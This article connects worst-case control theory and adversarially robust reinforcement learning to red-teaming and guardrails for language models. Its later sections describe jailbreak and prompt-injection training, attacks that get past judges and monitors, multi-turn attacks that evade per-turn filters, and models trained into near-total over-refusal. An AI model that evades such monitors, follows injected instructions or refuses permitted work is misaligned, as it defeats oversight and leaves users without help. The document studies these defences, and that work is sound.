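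AᵀP + PA + Q − P(BR⁻¹Bᵀ − γ⁻²DDᵀ)P = 0

AΣ + ΣAᵀ + DDᵀ − Σ(CᵀC − γ⁻²Q)Σ = 0

ρ(ΣP) < γ²

As in the 1989 solution, the equation for P is the one used when the state is measured, and the equation for Σ handles estimation. A large Σ means that the measurements leave the state uncertain. The last line is the coupling condition, where ρ is the spectral radius, the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue.

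Suppose the continuous boat, dx/dt = u + w₁, has a position sensor that measures y = x + w₂. Both equations have the solution γ/√(γ² − 1), which exists for every γ above 1. The coupling condition is stricter, because it requires the product of the two solutions, γ²/(γ² − 1), to be below γ², and this holds only if γ² is above 2. The noisy sensor therefore doubles the lowest cost per unit of disturbance energy that a design can approach, from 1 to 2.

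Bernhard's article defines γ* as the smallest level at which some controller can keep the payoff finite, but then states that the conditions are equivalent to γ ≤ γ*. That inequality is reversed, because the feasible levels lie above γ*, which is 1.41 for the boat. The conditions require ΣP < γ². At γ = 1.2, ΣP is 3.27 and γ² is 1.44, whereas at γ = 2, ΣP is 1.33 and γ² is 4. At γ* the two sides are equal, so the strict inequality fails. Doyle and colleagues correctly state that their version of the conditions holds exactly when some controller brings the norm strictly below γ.

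### Acting on the worst state

The controller keeps a running state x̂ and applies the feedback law for measured states to it:

u = −R⁻¹BᵀPx̂

dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + γ⁻²DDᵀPx̂ + (I − γ⁻²ΣP)⁻¹ΣCᵀ(y − Cx̂)

The third term in the second line assumes that the disturbance player acts as it would at the saddle point. The last term corrects x̂ whenever a measurement differs from the value x̂ predicts.

Bernhard calls x̂ the "worst case state". Almost any position of the boat is consistent with the readings if the disturbance player has used enough energy to falsify them, so the controller has to weigh how bad a position would be against how much energy it would have taken to hide it. Suppose that γ² = 3 and that the past readings fit best with a boat one metre out. The worst past payoff for a path ending at x is then 2.45(x − 1)² below its maximum, and the future payoff from x is 1.22x². The total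 is 1.22 at one metre, 2.45 at two metres and 1.22 again at three. The worst state is therefore two metres, and under the principle of minimax certainty equivalence, the engine responds as if the boat were there.

It also explains the coupling condition. If ΣP exceeded γ², the future cost would rise faster with distance than the penalty for hiding the boat. No state would then be the worst, because a boat farther out would always be worse.

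Unlike a Kalman filter's estimate, the worst-case estimate x̂ depends on the cost the controller is meant to minimise, because Q appears in the equation for Σ and P appears in the correction. As γ grows, both effects vanish and the controller approaches the LQG controller. The table shows this transition for the boat. The average cost is computed with white noise of unit strength in both the current and the sensor.

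| γ² | Correction gain | Average cost per second | Highest cost per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent (LQG) | 1 | 2.00 | 5.83 |
| 3 | 2.45 | 2.99 | 2.83 |
| 2.2 | 8.12 | 8.53 | 2.19 |

Near the limit, the controller corrects x̂ so fast that it practically acts on the latest raw reading, and most of the sensor noise reaches the engine.

Some control theorists considered this less of a true separation between estimation and control than LQG has, because x̂ depends on the cost. Bernhard disagrees in *A Separation Theorem for Expected Value and Feared Value Discrete Time Control*. He replaces sums with maxima and products with sums throughout probability theory. The expected value of a quantity φ then becomes its "feared value", the maximum over w of the sum of φ(w) and a cost density, which is zero for the likeliest w and negative elsewhere. The weights in the cost correspond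 to the Gaussian distribution, and the Kalman filter depends on that distribution just as much as x̂ depends on the cost.

### Nonlinear plants and information states

Certainty equivalence can fail when two states are equally bad. Suppose the sensor reads zero but may be wrong by up to one metre in either direction, the boat has one step left, and the cost is u² + (x + u)². The worst positions are 1 and −1, and the lowest achievable cost at each is 0.5 if the position is known. A controller that acts as if the boat were at 1 chooses u = −0.5, which gives a cost of 2.5 if the boat is really at −1, while leaving the engine off (u = 0) gives a cost of at most 1 wherever the boat is in that range.

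By Bernhard's separation theorem, the controller can safely use the value function for measured states if the order in which the controller minimises over u and the opponent maximises over x does not matter. This holds when the payoff is convex in u and concave in x. Didinsky, Başar and Bernhard, in *Structural properties of minimax policies for a class of differential games* (1993), extended the idea to games with several worst trajectories, where the resulting controllers still guarantee a bounded payoff.

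James and Baras (1995), in *Robust H∞ Output Feedback Control for Nonlinear Systems*, solved the general problem by giving up on a single worst state. Their information state is a function p(x), the worst payoff so far among all histories that fit the inputs and measurements and end at x. When a new measurement y arrives, the controller updates it by

new p(x) = max over x′ and w of [p(x′) + |z|² − γ²|w|²]

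where x′ and w must lead to the state x and produce the reading y. States that the measurements rule out get the value minus infinity. The controller always knows p, so the game with hidden states becomes a game with a fully known state, and dynamic programming applies again. James and Baras proved that if any controller can solve the problem from the measurements, one that acts on p can.

For a linear plant, p is a parabola, so a centre and a curvature describe it. Otherwise, p takes far more numbers to describe. If a designer stores p for the boat at 101 positions, the state of the new game has 101 variables, far too many to compute its value function on a grid. James and Baras call their solution "doubly infinite dimensional". They also note that p need not estimate the state accurately, because it keeps only what matters for the cost.

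### State-adversarial decision processes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formulated this problem for reinforcement learning in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. In a state-adversarial Markov decision process, the true state s evolves as usual, but the agent sees a state ŝ that an adversary picks from a set B(s) around s. For example, a GPS error of up to two metres doesn't move a car, but it may make the agent steer into a wall.

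For a fixed policy π, the worst adversary is easy to characterise. From the adversary's side, the agent is just part of the environment. The adversary's action is the state it reports, and its reward is the agent's with the sign reversed, so it faces an ordinary decision process. The agent's value against the worst adversary satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of E[r + βV(s′)]

where the agent draws its action from π(ŝ) and the plant moves from s to s′. As with the discounted safety values, repeated updates converge to a single solution when the number of states is finite.

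Finding the best policy is much harder. Zhang and colleagues proved that an optimal memoryless policy may not exist. Their example has three states, but a two-state version also works. In state 1 the agent earns 1 by moving to state 2, and in state 2 it earns 1 by staying. The other choices earn nothing. The adversary may report either state at any time, and the discount factor β is 0.99.

| Policy | Value from state 1 | Value from state 2 |
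|---|---|---|
| Move in 1, stay in 2, no adversary | 100 | 100 |
| Move in 1, stay in 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 |
| Always move | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 48.1 | 51.9 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 |

The policy that is best without an adversary earns nothing against one that swaps the two reports. An optimal policy would have to do at least as well as every other policy from both states. To match the 100 available from state 2, it must stay there with certainty, whichever state the adversary reports. But it would then also stay in state 1 and earn nothing from there, while a policy that tosses a coin earns 50. So no memoryless policy is optimal.

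The result is very different if the agent has memory and can also see its rewards. It can then stay once to find out which state it is in. If it earns 1, it is in state 2 and keeps staying, for a value of 100. If it earns nothing, it is in state 1, so it moves and then stays, for a value of 99.

### Smoother policies

An adversary can do little harm if the agent would act in nearly the same way on every state it might report. Zhang and colleagues proved that the worst adversary lowers a policy's value by at most

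2[1 + β/(1 − β)²] × (largest reward) × d

where d is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at a true state and at a permitted report. With β = 0.99 the factor in front of d is about 19,800 for rewards of at most 1, while the total value can't exceed 100. The bound therefore says nothing unless d is below half a percent. It motivates a defence more than it guarantees one.

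The defence adds a penalty during training for the largest change in action that any permitted report could cause. Zhang and colleagues tested it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a successor to TRPO, on robots, and let the attacker slightly shift the robots' normalised readings. The strongest of five attacks cut an ordinary agent's score on Humanoid from 5271 to 884. The agent trained with the penalty scored 6624 without attacks and 6074 under the strongest one. In the video game Pong, changing each pixel's brightness by 1/255 cut an ordinary agent's score from a perfect 21 to the minimum of −21, while the defended agent still scored 21.

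Simply training on attacked observations did very badly in the same tests. On Hopper, it reduced the score without attacks from 3168 to 174. The implementation may explain part of this drop, since a similar method in the same group's next paper scored 2755 on Hopper without attacks, though only 291 under the strongest attack.

Smoothness can also go too far. A boat whose engine never runs ignores every false reading, but drifts away with the current.

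### A learned adversary and an agent with memory

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to solve the adversary's decision process. The network proposes a change to the observation, and the method clips it to the permitted set. This attack needs no access to the agent's parameters. On Ant, it reduced an ordinary agent's score from 5687 to −872 by making the robot walk backwards, whereas the strongest earlier attack had reduced the score to 268.

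Their defence, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), updates the agent and this adversary in turn, as RARL does with an adversary that applies forces. An agent facing a fixed adversary of RARL's kind still has an ordinary decision process, but falsified observations make the process partially observed, so past observations carry information about the present. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave some agents an LSTM, a network with a memory. The table shows scores without attacks and under the worst of six types of attack, for the median agent of 21 training runs.

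| Task | Ordinary PPO | Smoothness | ATLA, no memory | ATLA with memory | Memory and smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3167 / 636 | 3705 / 1076 | 2559 / 976 | 3487 / 1224 | 3291 / 1772 |
| Walker2D | 4472 / 1086 | 4487 / 2908 | 3138 / 2213 | 3920 / 3219 | 3842 / 3239 |
| Ant | 5687 / −872 | 4292 / 2511 | 4894 / 33 | 5612 / 716 | 5359 / 3765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7117 / −660 | 3632 / 3028 | 5417 / 2170 | 5766 / 2485 | 6157 / 4806 |

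Zhang and colleagues write that ATLA without memory beats smoothness on Hopper and Walker2D, but their figures show the opposite. Memory alone doesn't help much either: an LSTM agent trained without an adversary scored −513 on Ant under attack. The combination did best on all four tasks, which fits the paper's argument that there are two separate weaknesses. The first is that neural networks overreact to tiny changes in their inputs, which smoothness addresses. The second is that the policy itself can be bad for an agent whose observations may be false, even when it is stored exactly in a table, as in the two-state example.

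Later work has not removed the conflict between ordinary and robust performance. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) still treats the possibility that no optimal robust policy exists as a central difficulty, although it mentions a 2024 smoothing method that improved both ordinary and robust scores.

### Beliefs and worst-case values

An agent that knows the plant's equations can do better than an LSTM by working out which states it could be in. Suppose a robot moves along numbered cells and its sensor may be off by one. If the sensor reads 5, the robot is in cell 4, 5 or 6. It moves one cell up, so it must now be in 5, 6 or 7. If the sensor reads 5 again, only 5 and 6 remain. This set of possible states is the agent's belief. It is James and Baras's information state for an adversary with a hard limit instead of a penalty, so each state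 is either possible or ruled out.

Xiaolin Sun and Zizhan Zheng's belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning chooses the action with the highest worst-case value over the states the agent believes possible, and makes the same worst-case assumption when it learns the values. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested the two uses of this assumption separately in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* to see which one provides the robustness. Their main test was a 5 by 5 grid where the reward is −1 for each step, 10 for a gold cell and −10 for a bomb, and episodes end after at most 1000 steps. The attacker could report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. The last column shows the worst result in each training run among 21 learned attackers and no attack, averaged over 500 runs.

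| How the agent learned its values | How it acts | No attack | Worst of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | Best action for the reported cell | 7 | −969 |
| Worst-case values | Best action for the reported cell | −15 | −976 |
| Worst-case values | Worst case over the belief | −687 | −744 |
| Ordinary values, attacked data | Best action for the reported cell | 7 | −950 |
| Ordinary values, attacked data | Worst case over the belief | −732 | −848 |

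Most of the robustness comes from the rule for choosing actions, and worst-case learning adds a smaller amount. A designer who uses worst-case learning but then deploys an ordinary policy, which takes less compute to run, therefore loses most of the robustness.

The full method is a poor tradeoff on this grid, however, because it gains 225 points in the worst case but loses almost 700 when nobody attacks. Even without an attacker, the belief contained between three and four cells on average, and some of these were often next to the bomb, so the agent avoided the danger until time ran out in 70 percent of episodes.

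A version with continuous positions and smaller errors worked much better. Against an attacker that searches for the most harmful report, the ordinary agent scored −20.8 and the agent with a belief scored 2.0. Without attacks, they scored 4.1 and 3.7. An agent that considered every position near the latest reading, but did not remember earlier readings, scored −26.0 under attack. Memory again accounts for the improvement, though the belief in this test relied on the true equations of motion.

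Bernhard's separation theorem suggests why the rule can go wrong. Ordinary values are based on the assumption that the agent will know its state from the next step on, and combining them with a worst case over the belief is optimal only if the order of minimising and maximising doesn't matter. This isn't guaranteed on a grid with four moves and a bomb. Sun and Zheng also showed that the update used to learn worst-case values does not always shrink errors, so there may be no solution for it to converge to.

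*TCRL* (2026) trains a separate network to estimate the worst-case safety cost in tasks with a safety limit, and uses that estimate as a constraint. It attacks the agent by changing its observations, with the changes linked from step to step.

### How the two theories differ

For a linear plant, the H-infinity controller needs to store only as many numbers as the plant has state variables. In a state-adversarial process, the agent may need its whole history, and the adversary then benefits from tracking what the agent remembers. Venkatesh and colleagues' full method scored −159 against attackers that saw only the true cell and −435 against attackers that also saw the agent's belief, so testing against only the weaker attackers would have made the defence look much better than it is.

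The limits on the adversary also differ. Suppose the boat's sensor always reads one metre too high. Under any of the controllers in the boat table, the boat settles one metre from its mooring, where the sensor reads zero, and the error can't be detected from the measurements. A state-adversarial process caps the error at each step, so the adversary can keep this offset forever without penalty, whereas H-infinity control penalizes the error's energy, so the penalty grows every second. However, the H-infinity adversary can also push the boat while it falsifies the readings, and a state-adversarial process doesn't prepare an agent for that push.

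For a linear plant, the H-infinity bound holds even against an opponent who knows the controller and its memory, but deep agents have no comparable guarantee. Zhang and colleagues proved that no permitted change to the pixels would alter any of their Pong agent's actions during the test games, which guarantees its score in those games. In RoadRunner, the proof covered only 47.5 percent of actions. They considered a certified score impossible for most tasks because the plant's dynamics are too complex. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) is part of a newer line of work that tries to certify a policy's performance directly.

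## Does adversarial training of language models follow the same logic?

A language model's input can mislead it, much as a false sensor reading can mislead a controller. The model receives the wording of a request but not its purpose, and some users word harmful requests to look innocent. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developer wanted it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while working for someone else. Developers search for these weaknesses by attacking their own models, a practice called red teaming.

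Early red teaming happened in separate rounds of attack and retraining. People, and from 2022 other language models, wrote prompts that got past a fixed model's safeguards, and developers then retrained the model to resist those prompts. Newer methods train an attacker and a defender together, much as RARL trains an adversary and a protagonist.

### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, have a single language model play against itself. Each round of their method, Self-RedTeam, goes as follows:

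1. The model receives a request, either harmful or harmless.
2. As the attacker, it rewrites the request. A harmful request should now look innocent, and a harmless one suspicious.
3. As the defender, it answers the new prompt without seeing the attacker's private reasoning.
4. A judge, which is a separate model, decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.
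5. Reinforcement learning updates the model from both roles' scores.

The table shows the defender's score if avoiding harm and refusing correctly are worth one point each. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's.

| Request | Refusal | Safe answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The game includes harmless requests because a defender that met only harmful ones could win by refusing everything.

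Liu and colleagues prove that if the two players reach a saddle point, all the defender's answers are safe by the judge's standard. The proof uses a simpler payoff, in which a harmful answer scores −1 and a refusal scores 0. A defender that always refuses scores at least 0, so the value of the game is at least 0. If some prompt produced a harmful answer, the attacker could send that prompt every time and lower the defender's score to −1, contradicting that bound.

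However, language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the argument limits only the average score on each prompt. A defender that gives a good answer half the time (+1) and a harmful one half the time (−1) averages 0, so the proof does not rule it out. Liu and colleagues also point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches the saddle point.

In tests on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak benchmark succeeded 74 percent of the time before training against a learning opponent and 37 percent afterwards. Training on a fixed set of attacks lowered the rate only to 51 percent, so the learning opponent helped. The trained model is still far from the saddle point, where no attack would succeed. An adaptive method that spreads its attack over several messages succeeded 66 percent of the time, down from 76 percent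 before training.

### Refusal and helpfulness

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that the game should not be zero-sum. If the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a proper refusal. The paper's method, AdvGame, instead rewards the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so gibberish benefits neither player.

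AdvGame also uses separate models for the two roles, because a model that writes harmful attacks on request is unsafe. Its judge compares two answers instead of scoring each one. For harmful requests, the judge prefers a deflection, which offers safe information on a related subject. Under the Self-RedTeam table, such an answer would score lower than a flat refusal.

The researchers, most of them at Meta, compared the methods on two open models. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives scores on a test of general usefulness.

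| Model | Training | Disguised harmful requests that succeed | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 69.6 | 100.0 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | 41.1 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvGame | 8.5 | 94.4 | 61.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 58.6 | 98.8 | 33.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-RedTeam | 11.5 | 72.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvGame | 6.4 | 69.9 | 41.0 |

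AdvGame makes Qwen safer with little loss elsewhere. The Llama model trained with AdvGame refuses 30 percent of harmless requests that look suspicious, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of compliance as "slightly decreased". On a second set of harmless requests, the same model became a little more willing to answer, so the measured effect depends on the test. Liu and colleagues report 93.6 percent compliance for their own Llama model, compared with 72.8 percent for the copy that Paulus and colleagues trained from the published code.

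The loss of helpfulness corresponds to the loss of nominal performance in control, and it can be much larger. Liu and colleagues also tested LLM-LAT, which trains a model against disturbances to its internal activations. After this training, Llama complied with almost no harmful requests, but on one benchmark the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 92.4 to 0.4 percent.

Researchers still disagree about the form of the game. According to *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), a zero-sum payoff stabilises self-play and prevents both players from improving their scores in ways that defeat the purpose of training. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains both players with several separate rewards and introduces the tasks in stages. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) still lists balancing safety and usefulness as an open problem. Comparing AdvGame with Self-RedTeam can't settle the disagreement,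 because the two methods also differ in their judges, their learning algorithms and whether the players share a model.

### Automated red teaming at OpenAI

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacker with about as much computing power as it uses for a production model's reinforcement learning. The paper cites Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an earlier example of adversarial training with reinforcement learning.

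GPT-Red mainly learns prompt injection. It may change one item that the defender reads, such as a search result, or a few unimportant files, and it scores nothing if it breaks these rules. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. The defender earns its reward by both resisting the attack and finishing its user's task, so it cannot win by doing nothing.

When GPT-Red trained against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow range of attacks, so the researchers used many defenders with different weaknesses. Vinitsky and colleagues had used several adversaries for a similar reason, to stop their protagonist from specialising.

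OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. In scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming competition that neither model had trained on, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4 percent of the time. When the researchers tested attacks and tasks they had deliberately kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 percent and 89 percent of the attacks. GPT-Red could revise its attacks during the test after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. An attacker newly trained against GPT-5.6 might do better.

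### The two games side by side

| Element | H-infinity control | Language model training |
|---|---|---|
| State | Numbers that determine the plant's future | The conversation so far |
| Control | A force or voltage | The defender's answer |
| Disturbance | A push, a sensor error or a modelling error | The attacker's message |
| Payoff | Energy of the penalised output | The judge's score |
| Price on the adversary | γ² per unit of energy | τ per unit of divergence from a reference model |
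| What the defender sees before acting | The state, but not the current push | The attacker's message |
| Result | A bound for every disturbance | Success rates for the attacks tried |

Both Self-RedTeam and AdvGame penalize the players for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before training. The penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as it was for the simulated drivers. AdvGame sets τ to 0.1. Suppose one prompt scores a point higher than all others, which here means that the judge prefers its result 73 percent of the time. At that setting, the best attacker sends this prompt 69 percent of the time if the reference model would write it once in 10,000 attempts, but only 0.002 percent of the time if the reference model would write it once in a billion.

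The defender reads the attacker's prompt before it answers, whereas the boat's controller can't measure a push in advance. If it could, its worst-case cost would halve. Paulus and colleagues show that if the defender could store a separate answer for every prompt, its best answer to each one would not depend on how often the attacker sends it. A designer could then fill in the answers one by one, without training an attacker. But the defender is a neural network that has to generalise from a limited number of prompts, so an attacker is useful for finding prompts where it generalises badly.

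This argument assumes that the prompt reveals whether the request is harmful. If harmful and harmless requests can have the same wording, the best response depends on how often each occurs. For example, if answering scores 1 for a harmless request and −1 for a harmful one, and refusing scores 0, the defender should answer only if fewer than half of the requests with that wording are harmful. The attacker can change that proportion, so the defender again has to consider the attacker when choosing its policy.

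### Which premises carry over?

The H-infinity guarantee measures every disturbance by its energy, but text has no equally natural measure. The divergence penalty measures how unusual an attack is, not how much harm it can do, and real attackers aren't subject to it. In AdvGame's results, for example, adaptive attacks written in ordinary language succeeded against its Qwen defender 7 to 10 percent of the time, but an attack that produces unreadable text, which the reference model would almost never write, succeeded 25 percent of the time. The same attack succeeded against Self-RedTeam's defender 23 percent of the time, so AdvGame's lead disappeared outside the kind of text its attacker trained on.

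A linear plant also responds in proportion to the disturbance, so one value of γ covers disturbances of every size. A language model may switch from refusing to complying when a few words change. Some finite γ still bounds the ratio of harm to change, because text changes in whole words and a change can't be arbitrarily small. But that bound may be too loose to be useful.

The rule for updating a conversation is to add each message to those before it. But there is no equation for how a person will react to an answer, or what harm will follow outside the conversation. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame avoid this problem by training on single exchanges, in which the state never evolves. This may be why Self-RedTeam does worse against attacks that develop over several messages. Wallace and colleagues note that GPT-Red, too, has had less training on such attacks.

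In the linear game, the designer can compute the disturbance player's best response, but researchers have to search for the best attack on a language model, so the highest success rate they find is only a lower bound on the worst case. AdvGame's attacker, allowed ten attempts at each request, succeeded 11 percent of the time against the Qwen defender that trained alongside it. The attack that produces unreadable text succeeded more than twice as often, so the training opponent was far from the worst case.

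The payoff is also uncertain. A control engineer chooses a cost function and can compute it exactly, whereas a judge can mistake a harmful answer for a safe one, and training rewards whatever the judge accepts. When Paulus and colleagues had the judge score answers one at a time, the scores during training looked better, but the success rate of disguised harmful requests rose from 8.5 to 30.8 percent. Liu and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam's gains persisted when different judges scored the answers, so the gains don't depend only on one judge's errors, though different judges can make the same mistakes.

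The zero-sum bound doesn't require an opponent with opposed interests, so it also covers disturbances such as wind. The difficulty is in choosing the payoff. If the payoff counts only harm, the defender learns to refuse everything. If it also counts helpfulness, a zero-sum attacker can lower the defender's score by making it produce gibberish. AdvGame instead uses an attacker that doesn't try to minimise the defender's score, so the defender's score against it is not a worst-case guarantee, even at an equilibrium.

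### Inheritance or analogy?

There is a good case that these methods belong to the same family as worst-case control. The designer wants a policy that does well against the most damaging opponent, the opponent adapts during training, and a penalty keeps the opponent within bounds. For Gaussian noise, the divergence penalty is exactly an energy penalty. In practice, both robots and language models overfit to a single opponent, and training against a variety of opponents helps.

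The historical link to H-infinity control is looser. Liu and colleagues base their theorem on the game theory of von Neumann and Nash. Paulus and colleagues call their method adversarial training, a term from earlier work on image classifiers. More importantly, the control guarantee depends on a measure of disturbance size, a model of the plant and a computable best response, and none of these has a working equivalent in language model training.

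Ablation tests also suggest that the game only partly explains AdvGame's success. The table shows how often disguised harmful requests succeeded against the Qwen defender after the researchers removed one feature at a time.

| Version of AdvGame | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 8.5 |
| Attacker does not learn to attack better | 16.6 |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 30.8 |
| Latest models, not running averages, generate the training text | 49.5 |

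Removing the learning opponent did less damage than removing the better judge or the averaging that steadies training. On HarmBench, another set of attacks, the opponent's learning made almost no difference: the result was 4.7 percent with it and 5.1 percent without it. The training method is therefore connected to the minimax game, but calling a defender "robust" in the sense of H-infinity control would be misleading.

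### Guardrails from control theory

A guardrail checks a language model's output while the model is running, much as a safety filter in a car monitors the driving and brakes when necessary. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies reachability to text as a model generates it. The state is the set of activations that the latest token, a word or part of a word, produces in one layer of the network. A classifier for offensive language supplies the safety margin, and a second network learns to predict the lowest margin that the rest of the answer will reach. When this prediction falls too low, the guardrail tries small random changes to the activations and applies the one with the highest predicted margin.

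They tested the method on prompts that had led five open models to write offensive text. The guardrail made 54 to 85 percent of the answers inoffensive, depending on the model, compared with 12 to 48 percent for two earlier methods. But the answers became less coherent (one included a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm"), and the same classifier supplied the training signal and scored the results.

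The monitor flagged 98 percent of unsafe answers from Llama 2, but also 25 percent of safe ones. If one answer in ten were unsafe, about 70 percent of the answers it flagged would be safe.

This version of reachability has no disturbance player. Karnik and Bansal assume that the model always chooses its most likely next token, and predict how the answer will continue if nobody interferes. They leave tests against adaptive attackers to future work.

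In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) define failure by the outcomes of a model's actions. Their guardrail protects language models that drive a simulated car or manage a shopping cart, and the margin is the distance to an obstacle or the money left in the budget. Refusing to act may be dangerous in a moving car, so the guardrail learns a recovery action as well as a warning.

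When the guardrail drove the car by itself, 77 percent of runs reached the goal safely, compared with 85 percent for a filter that knew the car's exact position. However, the guardrail overestimated its ability to recover and detected only 56 percent of the actions from which it could not. In the shopping test, it kept seven of eight carts within budget, as did GPT-4o without special training. The method needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which is much harder to build for medical advice than for a shopping cart. It also averages over possible outcomes instead of planning for an opponent.

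A barrier function is positive in safe states, and the controller must not let it fall too fast as it approaches zero. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) learns such functions from a language model's activations. Suppose the barrier's value is 2 and the rule allows it to fall by at most half its value per token. If the next token would reduce it to 0.5, BarrierSteer changes the activations just enough to keep it at about 1. A formula gives the correction directly, which makes this step 58 to 79 times as fast as in the closest earlier method.

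The guarantee applies only if the learned barrier correctly separates safe from unsafe text. The training data make this difficult, because every token in an unsafe answer is labeled "unsafe", even in a harmless opening sentence. The calculation also assumes the controller can move the activations freely, although the network determines how they change from one token to the next.

*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) uses a related tool, barrier Lyapunov control, to enforce a strict safety margin as a model writes. A worst-case version of any such guardrail would also have to withstand a disturbance, such as an unusual prompt. In the boat example, the engine can push directly against the current because both act through the same channel. An unusual prompt, however, may affect a language model in ways that the guardrail's corrections cannot cancel.

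Other guardrails follow the whole conversation. *TRACE* (2026) describes NBF-LLM, a filter that applies a learned barrier function to each turn. The filter was trained on conversations from attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo, but *TRACE* tests it as protection for a Llama model, which assumes that conversations with the two models develop in similar ways. *D-Judge* (2026) finds that attacks over several turns still succeed at a substantial rate when individual turns are blocked after a filter detects malicious intent.

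*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) treats a conversation as a state-adversarial decision process, with a limit on the attacker's message at each turn. If the model stays safe in each turn with probability at least p, from any safe state and against any permitted message, it stays safe for k turns with probability at least pᵏ. With p = 0.99, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 82 percent over 20 turns and 37 percent over 100. This bound shrinks towards zero as the conversation gets longer, whereas the H-infinity inequality keeps the same γ however long the task lasts.

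The value of p must also hold in the middle of a conversation, which tests of isolated prompts don't measure. *Alignment Is Local* (2026) tested agents that operate software through its graphical interface, with a guardrail in place. Attacks over four turns succeeded about 20 percentage points more often than separate single-turn attempts. Attacks on Claude succeeded 44.2 percent of the time over several turns with the guardrail, compared with 33.7 percent for single attempts without it.
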